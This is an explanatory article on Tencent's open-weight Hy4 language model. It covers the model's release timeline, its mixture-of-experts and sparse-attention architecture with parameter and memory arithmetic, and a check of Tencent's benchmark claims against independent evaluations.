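# Tencent's Hy4: how the open-weight model works, how to check the claims made for it, and how to run it

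## What Hy4 is and how it was released

Hy4 is a large language model from Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging app WeChat and a large video-game business. It takes in text, images and video, answers in text, and can operate software on a computer. "Hy" stands for Hunyuan, Tencent's name for its family of models and the team that builds them. Tencent released an early version, Hy4 preview, on 28 August 2026. It launched Hy4 on 4 November and made the model available for anyone to download on 20 November. Hy4 and the preview are the same size but differ in ability, so test results for one don't apply to the other.

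### The basic terms

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with the input text. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the output. Hy4 has 770 billion of them. In *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, the software developer Willison (2026) put the preview's download at 1.56 terabytes, which is about two bytes per parameter. Hy4 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so only 49 billion parameters (about 6%) are active at any one step.

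Those pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The preview has a fixed vocabulary of 120,832 tokens, according to Tencent's *Hy4 preview*, the model card, or technical description, that accompanies the download. Providers also bill by the token, and usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it takes in. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once. Hy4's is about one million, enough for several long novels, but the instructions, the documents, the conversation so far and the model's own reasoning all have to fit inside it. Models of this kind write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can be long, and the user waits for it and generally pays for it.

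Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, recalled at a company conference in June 2026 how pleased researchers once were when a model continued "The capital of China is" with "Beijing". (Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* carries the conversation in machine translation, so his exact wording is uncertain.) After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, software or a person grades the attempts, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever earned good grades. A model trained against a poor test becomes good at that test, so the choice of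 evaluation matters. Yao thinks getting it right is the most critical part of post-training.

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Yao's doctoral work produced ReAct, an early method for building agents. By his account, one night in July 2022 he connected a language model to a small program he had written for looking things up in Wikipedia, and the model answered a question from the page over several turns. WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent and the main product built on Hy4, does roughly the same thing with a company's files and a spreadsheet program instead of Wikipedia. Computer use goes further, with the model operating the screen, mouse, keyboard or command line as a person would.

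Tencent calls its models "open-source", but Willison's term for the preview, "open weight", is more exact. Weights are the model's parameters in downloadable form. With open-source software, anyone can rebuild the program from the code its programmers wrote. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be the training data and the full training code. For the preview, Tencent offers the weights in two numerical formats, instructions for running them and a guide to fine-tuning, which means further training on one's own examples. It does not offer the training data. A company can therefore run and alter the model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check whether a particular test question was in the training text.

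### The 2026 rebuild and Hy3

Hy4 came out of a reorganisation that began in December 2025. Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025) reported that Tencent had set up three departments, for AI infrastructure, AI data and a data computing platform, and had made Yao its chief AI scientist. He came from OpenAI, where he had worked on the agent products Operator and Deep Research.

In March 2026 Tencent dissolved its AI Lab, founded in 2016, and moved some of the staff to Yao's Hunyuan team, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). The head of the multimodal department, which works on images and other non-text media, was to report to a different executive. In July Tencent merged the multimodal and language-model teams into one department under Yao, as Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) reported. Hy4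 gained vision a little over three months later. The merger may have helped, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

Tencent (2026) said that in February the team also began replacing its systems for pre-training and reinforcement learning. In June, Yao said that a developer has to get the infrastructure and the data right, and that the algorithms are "relatively simple". He also said that the team had made massive changes to its data and evaluations.

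The first model from the new systems, according to Tencent's *Hy3 preview*, appeared on 24 April. Hy3 preview had 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, and a context window of 256,000 tokens. Reviewers found its actual performance somewhat disappointing, according to 김 (2026) in *[테크 차이나] 텐센트, 차세대 AI 모델 'Hy3' 정식 공개…코딩·에이전트 성능 강화*, a report for a Korean technology newspaper. The final Hy3 followed on 6 July. Tencent had kept the same architecture, improved the quality and variety of the training data, and greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning.

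### From Hy4 preview to Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 preview on 28 August, less than eight weeks after Hy3. It has 2.6 times as many parameters as Hy3, more than twice as many active parameters and a context window about four times as long. Tencent published the weights with the announcement under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

Ten weeks later, on 4 November, Tencent announced the final version. Hy4 could now take in images, and Tencent said it could handle fine-grained image processing, complex charts and mathematical problems with a visual part. It could also use a computer, through the command line or through windows and menus, and had special training on professional software such as the 3D program Blender. Dotson (2026) reported in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* that Tencent had scaled up both pre-training and post-training.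 TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) gives the clearest account of the final version's size and inputs.

| | Hy4 preview | Hy4 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 28 August 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
| Downloadable weights | 28 August 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Input | Text only | Text, images and video |
| Computer use | No | Yes, by command line and graphical interface |
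| Training | Tencent acknowledged room for more of both stages | More pre-training and post-training, by Tencent's account |
| Total parameters | 770 billion | 770 billion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 49 billion |
| Context window | About 1 million tokens | About 1 million tokens |

Two of these rows need a qualification. TechNode gives 770 billion as the size of Hy4's "language backbone", so the figure presumably excludes whatever component converts images into a form the backbone can use. The row on training relies on Tencent's own account, which gives no quantities. The backbone did not grow, so a bigger language model cannot explain any improvement over the preview. More text, better data and more reinforcement learning are all possible reasons, but an outsider cannot tell which of them was responsible.

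### Sixteen days without the weights

At the launch Tencent promised the weights "in the coming days", and it released them sixteen days later. Until then, anyone could use Hy4, but only through hosted services. It was available in WorkBuddy, in the programming agent CodeBuddy, in the chatbot Yuanbao and in other Tencent products. Developers could reach it through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another, either on Tencent's own cloud or through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026) mentions a limited free quota in WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy from 4 to 15 November. Outsiders could also test the hosted model, and the evaluation company Vals AI published scores on launch day.

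Nobody outside Tencent could get a copy of the model yet. A bank that does not let client files leave its premises could not try Hy4 on them. A laboratory could not fine-tune it or examine its parameters. A developer who built a product on it had no copy to fall back on if Tencent changed the version behind the interface. Tencent had also not yet published the system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model for dangers.

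Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026), published the day after the launch, noted that the licence terms for the final version were not yet public and that Tencent had not confirmed whether all of the preview's specifications still held. TechNode was already describing Hy4 as a 770-billion-parameter model, so the uncertainty was probably small, but anyone buying hardware that week had to assume the specifications had not changed. The best substitute for the final version was the preview, which people could download and run throughout, although they could not use it for vision or computer use.

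Tencent launched Hy4 flash, a smaller and cheaper model than the flagship Hy4, in its apps and API on 16 November and released the weights two days later, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026). The full Hy4 weights followed on 20 November, again under Apache 2.0, with deployment instructions, material for fine-tuning and a safety evaluation card.

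Test scores from before 20 November come from the hosted model. The downloadable model is probably the same, but we have only Tencent's word for that until somebody repeats a test on the published weights and gets a matching result.

### Why Tencent releases previews first

Tencent has now twice released a preview and followed it with an official version about ten weeks later. In August it called this a "preview-first approach", in which it publishes an early version, collects reactions from people doing real work, and uses them to build the official release. In the preview's model card, Tencent put it more bluntly, writing that the team "would rather ship early and hear what breaks".

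Yao explained his reasoning more fully in June. He said public benchmarks have some value, but developers easily overfit to them, which raises a model's scores without making it better at real work. Benchmark questions also tend to be long, precise and self-contained, whereas users type a vague sentence or two and then keep asking follow-up questions. Running a preview inside a product gives the team thousands of these real conversations, which reveal basic faults that leaderboards miss. To attract users it could learn from, Tencent offered Hy4 preview free for two weeks in WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy.

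The argument is reasonable, and it fits the fact that Hy3 improved between its disappointing preview and its final version. But that improvement is weak evidence, because Tencent also spent those ten weeks on better data and much more reinforcement learning, which would probably have improved the model even without user complaints.

Tencent named the Hy4 preview's main faults on the day it came out. The model spent longer than necessary reasoning through complex tasks and tended to over-verify its own work. In one harmless example, Willison asked the preview to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and its written reasoning considered and rejected a helmet, then sunglasses, then water. Willison quoted the passage for its clipped English, not as a complaint. He also found that the preview had only two reasoning settings, "high" and none at all, so users could not choose a moderate amount.

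Twelve weeks later, the model still had this fault. On 21 November, Beijing time, the day after the full weights came out, Yao and the Hunyuan team took questions for two hours on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. One user objected that Hy4 sometimes takes too long. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that the team called overlong reasoning a known issue in a model built to maximise intelligence, and the hardest behaviour to fix in post-training. The team said it had used reinforcement learning to keep the reasoning shorter in Hy4 flash. It also saw significant room for improvement in Hy4, above all in post-training, and said it expects the next generation to have far more parameters.

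## How the model is built and what each design choice saves

The dimensions of Hy4 preview are public, down to the width of its matrices, so an outsider can work out how much memory and computation most of its parts need. TechNode gives the same total size, active size and context window for Hy4 itself, and Local Model Watch's *Tencent Hy4 マルチモーダルMoEモデルの公開* (2026), a Japanese release notice, gives the same total size. The finer figures below, such as the number of layers and experts, describe the preview. They very probably hold for Hy4 too, because changing the number of layers or experts would normally change the totals and require retraining much of the model. It is still safer to check any figure you depend on in the configuration file that comes with Hy4's weights.

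Most of the table comes from Tencent's model card. The head sizes come from SGLang's guide to Tencent's preview, and the exact context length comes from vLLM's recipe for the same preview. SGLang and vLLM are programs for running large models on servers.

| Part | Hy4 preview | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 78 | Processing stages, one after another |
| Hidden size | 6,144 | Numbers that represent one token between layers |
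| Experts per layer | 256 routed, 1 shared | In 77 of the 78 layers |
| Experts used per token | 8 routed, 1 shared | In each of those layers |
| Inner width of an expert | 2,048 | |
| Inner width of the first layer's block | 18,432 | The first layer has no experts |
| Attention heads | 64 | Parallel comparisons with earlier tokens |
| Size of a head | 256 | Of a key's 256 numbers, 192 are for content and 64 for position |
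| Query compression | 2,048 | |
| Key-value compression | 512 | Numbers stored per token and layer |
| Indexer | 32 heads of 128 | Selects 2,048 earlier tokens |
| Residual streams | 4 | Parallel copies of the running result |
| Vocabulary | 120,832 tokens | |
| Context window | 1,048,576 tokens | |
| Draft layer | 10 billion parameters, 0.7 billion active | Extra to the 770 billion |

### One token's path

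When someone types "The capital of China is", the software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a list of 6,144 numbers, taken from a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. At this point the list for "is" would be the same in any sentence. The model's 78 layers then have to change it into a list that yields the prediction "Beijing".

Each layer changes the list in two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, which is how information about China gets into the numbers for "is". The second, the feed-forward step, works on one token at a time. It multiplies the list by large matrices, which appear to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the list into 120,832 scores, one for each token that could come next. The software picks one of the highest-scoring tokens, adds it to the text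 and starts again.

In the first layer, the feed-forward step is a single block that every token passes through. In the other 77 layers, it is a mixture of experts. A small matrix, the router, scores each of the 256 routed experts for each token. The eight with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A shared expert also processes every token, so the routed experts don't all have to learn the same common material.

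According to the SGLang guide to Tencent's preview, the router uses a sigmoid, a function that puts each expert's score between 0 and 1 independently of the others. With softmax, a common alternative, raising one expert's score lowers the rest. The model chooses experts separately for each token in every layer. Any specialisation among the experts develops during training and isn't assigned by people.

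### Where the 770 billion parameters are

An expert of the usual design contains three matrices of 6,144 by 2,048. Tencent doesn't state the number three, but the SGLang guide names the function inside the experts, SwiGLU, which normally takes three matrices. On that assumption:

- One expert has 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 = 37.7 million parameters.
- All the experts together have 37.7 million × 257 × 77 = 747 billion.
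- The experts that process one token have 37.7 million × 9 × 77 = 26 billion.

The experts hold 97% of the model's 770 billion parameters but only a little over half of the 49 billion active for each token. The 23 billion parameters outside the experts count toward both totals because every token uses all of them.

| Part | Total (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 747.0 | 26.2 |
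| Attention matrices | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Gates on the attention output, if full size | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Vocabulary tables, one for input and one for output | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| First layer's block, routers and indexers | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum | About 770 | About 49 |

The third row is an inference. The published head sizes account for about 13 billion parameters in attention, and without the gates the sum falls short by nearly 8 billion. A gate matrix of 6,144 by 16,384 (64 heads times 256) in each layer would fill the gap almost exactly. The close fit also supports the assumption that each expert has three matrices.

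The mixture of experts cuts the multiplication per token to about a sixteenth of what a model using all 770 billion parameters would do. It does not save memory, because the next token may use any of the experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. The model therefore needs a server with several large chips. Using four routed experts per layer instead of eight would remove only 11.6 billion of the 49 billion active parameters, so sparser routing could save only a limited amount of further arithmetic.

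### A compressed record of each token

In the attention step, each layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It multiplies the new token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to measure how relevant each one is. It then turns the results into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the values. The model does this in 64 parallel heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

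Storing the key-value cache in full would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, because each of the 64 heads has 256 numbers for the key and 256 for the value. At two bytes per number, the cache for a full context window would take more than five terabytes.

Hy3 reduced the cache with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Tencent lists 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads for Hy3 preview, with a head dimension of 128, and vLLM's *Hy3 Usage Guide* confirms the 8 key-value heads for the final Hy3. The cache therefore stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, counting both keys and values.

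Hy4 preview uses multi-head latent attention, a method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Each layer compresses the information it keeps about a token into a list of 512 numbers, the latent vector, and stores only that. Each head has its own trained matrices for computing its keys and values from the latent vector, so the heads can still differ even though they share it.

At two bytes per number, Hy4's 78 layers of 512 numbers take about 80 kilobytes per token, or 84 gigabytes for a full window of 1,048,576 tokens. Hy3's 80 layers of 2,048 numbers take 328 kilobytes per token, or 86 gigabytes for its full window of 262,144 tokens. A full window therefore takes about the same amount of memory in either model, although Hy4's holds four times as many tokens.

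The 84 gigabytes leave out two smaller items. Each layer also stores 64 numbers that encode the token's position, which raises the total to about 94 gigabytes. The sparse-attention system described next also stores some data. According to the SGLang guide, the whole cache takes about 95 kilobytes per token, or roughly 100 gigabytes for a full window.

### Attending to 2,048 tokens out of a million

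Compression makes the record of each token smaller, but ordinary attention would still read a million of them to write one more token. DeepSeek Sparse Attention avoids this. DeepSeek-AI described the method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and the preview uses it with the same limit of 2,048 tokens. It works as follows:

1. For every token, a small component called the lightning indexer stores a short key, which has 128 numbers in the preview.
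2. When a new token arrives, the indexer makes 32 short queries from it and multiplies each query with the short key of every earlier token.
3. It sets negative results to zero and adds up the 32 results for each earlier token, using weights that also depend on the new token. The sum is that earlier token's score.
4. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and the 64 full attention heads read the compressed records of those tokens only.

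In symbols, the score of earlier token s for new token t is

I(t,s) = Σⱼ w(t,j) · ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s)),

where j runs over the indexer's heads, q and k are the short queries and keys, w is the weight and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The indexer has to learn which tokens matter. DeepSeek started from an existing model with ordinary attention, froze everything except the indexer, and trained the indexer to reproduce the model's attention pattern. This warm-up used 2.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek then turned on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained the whole model on another 944 billion, so that the rest of the model could adapt to attending to fewer tokens. It is unknown whether Tencent followed the same two stages.

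*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports no substantial loss on short or long tasks compared with the model DeepSeek started from. The two models' ratings were close in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. The sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents, and also did better on Fiction.liveBench, another outside long-context test. Some of the four-point gain could come from the extra training, so the results suggest that the selection did no visible harm, but they don't establish that reading less improved the model's understanding.

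However, DeepSeek trained on sequences of 128,000 tokens, where the 2,048 tokens the indexer selects are about one in 64. In a full Hy4 window they are one in 512, so the indexer has to pick them from eight times as many candidates. The tests on DeepSeek's model don't measure how well that works.

The cache and the indexer's work still grow with the length of the text. The cache grows because any earlier token may be among the next 2,048 selected, so its record has to stay in memory. The indexer's work grows because it scores every earlier token each time. If L is the number of tokens and k is the number selected, the main attention over a whole text needs work proportional to L × k, but the indexer's work is still proportional to L², so it quadruples when the text doubles in length.

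The indexer does little work per token, but it scores every earlier token, while the main attention processes only the selected ones. In the preview, scoring one earlier token takes 32 × 128 = 4,096 multiplications. Attending to one selected token takes about 70,000, if the heads work directly on the compressed record as they do in DeepSeek's implementation. The indexer does more multiplications than the main attention once the context exceeds about 35,000 tokens, and about thirty times as many at a million tokens.

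### One selection for four layers

IndexCache runs the indexer in only some of the layers. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, proposed it in March 2026. Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) observed in *IndexCache* that adjacent layers mostly select the same tokens, with an overlap of 70 to 100%. They therefore let a few layers run their own indexers and had each of the others reuse the selection from the nearest earlier layer that had one. The reusing layers still compute their own attention.

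In the preview, one layer in four has a working indexer, according to the SGLang guide. With an indexer in every layer, the preview would need about 335 billion multiplications for indexing each new token at the end of a full window. With one in four, it needs about 86 billion. For comparison, the 49 billion active parameters account for about 49 billion multiplications, the sparse attention itself for 11 billion, and ordinary attention over the whole window would take 5,700 billion. (Indexers use 8-bit numbers, which chips multiply faster, so the differences in time will be smaller than these counts suggest.)

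Bai and colleagues measured the speed on a 30-billion-parameter model built from GLM-4.7-Flash, running on Nvidia H100 chips. With 200,000 tokens of input and a quarter of the indexers, the wait before the first token fell from 19.5 seconds to 10.7 (1.82 times as fast). Output speed for a single user rose from 58 to 86 tokens per second (1.48 times). With the cache full, each chip's total output rose from 197 to 297 tokens per second. At 10,000 tokens, the first token came only 1.27 times as fast, because the indexer accounts for a smaller share of the work at that length. On GLM-5, which is close to Hy4 in size at 744 billion parameters, they report a speedup of at least 1.3 times beyond 100,000 tokens.

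The effect on quality depended on how the layers were chosen and whether the model was retrained. The scores below are averages over five long-context tests.

| Model | Indexers kept | Which layers keep them | Retrained for sharing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | All | | No | 50.2 |
| 30 billion | 1 in 4 | Evenly spaced | No | 43.0 |
| 30 billion | 1 in 4 | Chosen by search | No | 49.9 |
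| 30 billion | 1 in 8 | Chosen by search | No | 46.1 |
| 30 billion, second baseline | All | | No | 51.0 |
| 30 billion | 1 in 4 | Evenly spaced | Yes | 50.6 |
| GLM-5 | All | | No | 78.4 |
| GLM-5 | 1 in 4 | Evenly spaced | No | 72.7 |
| GLM-5 | 1 in 4 | Chosen by search | No | 78.0 |

The search turns off one indexer at a time, always the one whose removal least harms the model's predictions on a sample of text. This works because some layers depend on their own selection far more than others. Retraining is an alternative. Once Bai and colleagues had trained each remaining indexer to match the average attention pattern of all the layers it serves, even spacing was good enough. General reasoning hardly suffered in any version that kept a quarter of the indexers. Careless sharing did almost all its damage on long texts. On GLM-5, the largest drop was on GraphWalks, a test of following links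 through a large network, where the score fell from 92.7 to 74.9.

The preview's one-in-four pattern is evenly spaced, and evenly spaced patterns lost six or seven points without retraining but almost nothing with it. Tencent presumably trained the model with sharing in place, but the model card doesn't say so. This is worth asking Tencent about, because a mistake here would show up only in the long documents and agent sessions that people want a million-token window for.

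Some evidence suggests that reusing a selection loses information even when test scores hold up. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan et al., 2026) lets groups of layers share a compressed store of indexer data, from which each layer makes its own selection. With neither method retrained, LatentIndex's selections captured up to 3.28 percentage points more of the attention the heads would have given the full text than IndexCache's did. Sharing among four layers also reduced the indexer's storage on DeepSeek-V3.2 by 61.1%. The paper appeared in October, too late for Tencent's preview, but a later model might use the method.

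### Gates and four residual streams

Two further changes add some overhead to improve quality or stabilize training. The first is the gate on the attention output, which appeared in the parameter sum. It multiplies each number in the output by a factor that depends on the token, so the layer can reduce whatever isn't useful. If the gates are as large as the sum suggests, they make up about 16% of the active parameters, which is a large share for a refinement. The SGLang guide also lists an attention sink in each head. Attention weights have to add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and the sink takes up the weight that would otherwise go to an arbitrary token.

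The second concerns the path between layers. In an ordinary design, all 78 layers would add their results to a single running list of 6,144 numbers, called the residual stream. The preview keeps four such lists, and small gates determine how much of each list a layer reads and how much of its result goes back into each. Early results can then stay in one list while later layers mostly use another. The attention heads and experts still receive one list of the usual width, so the extra lists add little arithmetic and nothing to the KV cache.

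Tencent calls this identity hyper-connections, or iHC. DeepSeek-V4 has a related design that also mixes the lists with one another between layers and uses Sinkhorn normalisation to keep the mixing balanced. Tencent's version leaves out the mixing, which is presumably why it is called "identity", since in mathematics the identity is the operation that changes nothing. According to the SGLang guide, code for one version will not work for the other.

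### Drafting tokens ahead

A language model writes one token at a time, and for a single user the chip spends most of each step fetching parameters from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. Speculative decoding uses this idle time. A small, fast component predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. The full model keeps the predictions up to the first mistake and replaces that one with its own token. This check can preserve the model's normal behaviour exactly, so the user gets text of the same quality sooner.

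The preview has a built-in layer for drafting, with 10 billion parameters. That is about the size of one more ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, whose experts hold 9.7 billion parameters by the same arithmetic as before. The download includes the draft layer. Willison reported a size of 1.56 terabytes, which at two bytes per parameter is 780 billion parameters, or the backbone's 770 billion plus the draft layer's 10 billion.

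Drafting one token uses 0.7 billion parameters, against 49 billion for a full step. The settings in vLLM's *Hy4-preview (Experimental)*, a guide for Huawei's Ascend chips, have the layer draft three tokens at a time, so one pass of the full model can yield between one and four. The yield depends on how often the drafted tokens are right, and Tencent's card gives no figure for that. The gain is also smaller than in a dense model, because four tokens may need up to 32 different routed experts in a layer, and the chip has to fetch them all. The SGLang guide recommends turning drafting off for batch jobs with many simultaneous requests. The chips are already busy in those jobs, so checking wrong drafts wastes compute.

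### Why latent attention, and why not sparser experts

Tencent nearly decided against latent attention because of drafting. The Hunyuan team described the choice in a Reddit question-and-answer session on 21 November. 东方财富网's *像赌一把全押” 腾讯姚顺雨领衔混元开源后的一场深夜问答* (2026), a report from China's National Business Daily, gives the fullest account. The team went back and forth between latent and grouped-query attention for quite some time. Latent attention gave a better model for the same cache size but needed far more arithmetic.

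By the published dimensions, each number in Hy3's cache takes part in 8 multiplications per new token, because eight heads share it. In the preview, all 64 heads use the same record, once as keys and once as values, so each number takes part in about 120. Speculative decoding needs spare arithmetic capacity, and without sparse attention, latent attention over a long text uses that capacity up. With sparse attention, the heads read at most 2,048 records, so the extra multiplication stays manageable however long the text gets, and the team chose latent attention.

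The team also explained why Hy4 flash, the smaller model, doesn't activate a lower share of its parameters, as some competitors do (2.9% in one case). This account comes from 钛媒体's *姚顺雨现身Reddit答问两小时*, an article labeled as AI-generated, so the details need some caution. The team compared the options by training series of models of increasing size. It found that adding experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed made better use of the computation, but cutting active parameters while keeping the total fixed noticeably hurt quality. It added that a very sparse model fills a chip's memory without keeping its arithmetic units busy, so a model of the same total size with more active parameters could run just as fast.

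This is right when memory is the bottleneck, as it is for a company with a few servers and a modest number of users. For a provider with enough traffic to keep its chips busy, every active parameter adds to the cost of a token, so sparser experts look better. Tencent has moved slightly in that direction, reducing the active share from 7.1% in Hy3 to 6.4% in Hy4.

### Images and video

Vision is the only apparent addition to the design in the final version. Neither TechNode nor the Beijing News report *腾讯混元发布Hy4，首次引入视觉理解能力* (韦, 2026) describes the component that handles images.

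TechNode's term "language backbone" suggests the standard design, in which a separate and much smaller network, the vision encoder, divides a picture into patches and converts each patch, or small group of patches, into a list of numbers as long as the one that represents a text token. These lists join the text tokens in the sequence, and the backbone processes them the same way. A video becomes a series of frames. If Hy4 works this way, pictures take up space in the context window and the KV cache just as text does, and a long video could use much of both. The configuration file would show whether Hy4 has an encoder and how large it is.

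### What Tencent borrowed, and what it tested

Tencent describes the preview's architecture as "inspired by DeepSeek and GLM", and the card links to the papers on DeepSeek-V3.2 and IndexCache. Latent attention and sparse attention come from DeepSeek, and IndexCache comes from GLM. The drafting layer also has a precedent in DeepSeek-V3, which had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, lists training to predict several tokens at once among that model's features, along with latent attention and a mixture of experts. According to the SGLang guide, Tencent developed its own versions of the residual streams, the expert routing and the attention gates.

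Borrowing made sense because other companies had already tested these parts at full size. Tencent did less of that testing itself. Developers usually test a feature with an ablation study, in which they train smaller versions of a model with the feature changed or removed and see what difference it makes. In the account that 东方财富网 carried, a team member said that the move from Hy3 to Hy4 was very hard and that they had not run many detailed ablations, so a lot was uncertain when training began. The team member said training then went unexpectedly smoothly, and felt like going all in on a bet and winning. 钛媒体 reports instead that ablations on the training data fell short of expectations. The first account is more likely to be accurate, since it quotes the answer at length.

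Between Hy3 and the preview, Tencent changed the type of attention, widened the layers, increased the number of routed experts from 192 to 256, and more than doubled the number of parameters. Because there are few ablations, the preview's scores are evidence that the combination works but provide little evidence about any one part. Tests on DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models provide evidence for sparse attention and IndexCache. The card doesn't compare the model with and without the gates or the four residual streams, so a developer thinking of copying either would have to run that experiment.

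## Checking Tencent's benchmark and blind-test claims

In its launch announcement, Tencent ranked Hy4 "among the world's leading open-source AI models", which could describe a model in first place or sixth. Much of Tencent's evidence comes from tests it designed or ran itself, so the independent results should come first.

### Independent results

The evaluation company Vals AI published its scores for the hosted Hy4 on launch day. Radar Digital reported that Hy4 scored 59.35% on the Vals Index, a combined score for practical tasks, and ranked 13th of 33 models. Three open-weight models ranked above it: Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. The other nine above it must be closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Ranking fourth among the open models is enough to support Tencent's claim if "leading" means near the top.

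The preview scored 53.21% on the same index, so the final version gained about six points. Its score on terminal tasks, in which a model works through the command line, rose much more, from 8.08% to 39.39%. Those percentages correspond to 8 and 39 successes in 99 attempts, a difference far too large to be due to chance. This rise may also explain most of the gain in the index. If terminal tasks make up about a fifth of the index, a 31-point rise there would add six points to the total even if nothing else had improved. Hy4's advantage over the preview may therefore be smaller on other kinds of work.

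Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, runs a second combined measure, the Intelligence Index. Version 5 came out on 27 October, eight days before Hy4. The table below lists the index's tests and their weights. The last column comes from Artificial Analysis' *Hy3*, a page of results for Tencent's previous model, and gives a rough baseline for Hy4.

| Test | Weight | Task | Hy3's score |
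|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Long office projects with thousands of source files | 950 (rating from comparisons between models) |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows in online business software | 18.4% |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents | 11.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Code changes, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept them | |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Programming and other work on the command line | 0.5% |
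| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 research tasks on the command line | |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 private physics problems, with a tool for running code | |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Factual questions, with a third of the weight for not making up answers | |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 very hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 11.6% |

Tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the index. A developer can train on a public test, by accident or on purpose, but not on questions it has never seen.

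When version 5 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 57 and 55, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46, 12 points behind Opus, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. In November, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, 19 points above Kimi's October result.

Artificial Analysis also reported that this gap had been only 3 points before. New closed models may account for some of the change. But version 5 also relied more on private tests, which would widen the gap if open models had earlier scored well partly because they were familiar with public questions. The firm's figures can't separate the two explanations. Until someone does, it is sensible to discount any developer's reported scores on public tests a little, including Tencent's.

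Artificial Analysis now directs visitors from its Hy3 page to Hy4, so readers can look up the current model's index score. Only a version 5 score can be compared with Kimi's 46, because earlier versions used different tests. The Vals ranking suggests that Hy4 should score somewhat below Kimi. A score within a few points of 46 would support Tencent's claim, while a score ten points lower would suggest that the Vals Index happens to favour Hy4's strengths.

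### Tencent's own tables

Tencent published a table of benchmark results with the launch. In it, Hy4 beat DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and some other models on several public tests of programming, search and office work, but remained behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, according to 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！抢先实测操作微信、3D建模，价格看齐DeepSeek，昇腾生态已联动* (2026), a hands-on review by a Chinese technology site with early access to the model.

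Tencent concedes in its blog post that a large gap to the top closed models remains. The gap is widest on hard tests that Tencent built for internal use, which cover frontier mathematics, long programming projects, improving AI models and answering questions about images. A company has little reason to invent a weakness, so this admission is more credible than the favourable comparisons. It is also consistent with the Vals Index, where nine closed models rank above Hy4.

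The result against DeepSeek needs more care, because Vals AI ranked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash above Hy4. Both findings can be right, since Hy4 can win several tests that Tencent chose to report while DeepSeek's model does better on average across the tests that Vals AI chose. The table therefore shows that Hy4 is competitive with DeepSeek's model at some kinds of work, but not that it is the better model.

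Tencent also published the base model, which is Hy4 after pre-training and before post-training. The rows below come from Tencent's comparison of it with the two DeepSeek-V4 base models, which Local Model Watch reprinted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the larger of the two. All figures are percentages that Tencent measured.

| Test | Task | Hy4 base | DeepSeek-V4-Pro base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash base | Hy3 preview base |
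|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 91.6 | 91.1 | 89.7 | 87.5 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 62.7 | 54.8 | 52.5 | 52.3 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 57.2 | 52.1 | 31.3 | 26.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
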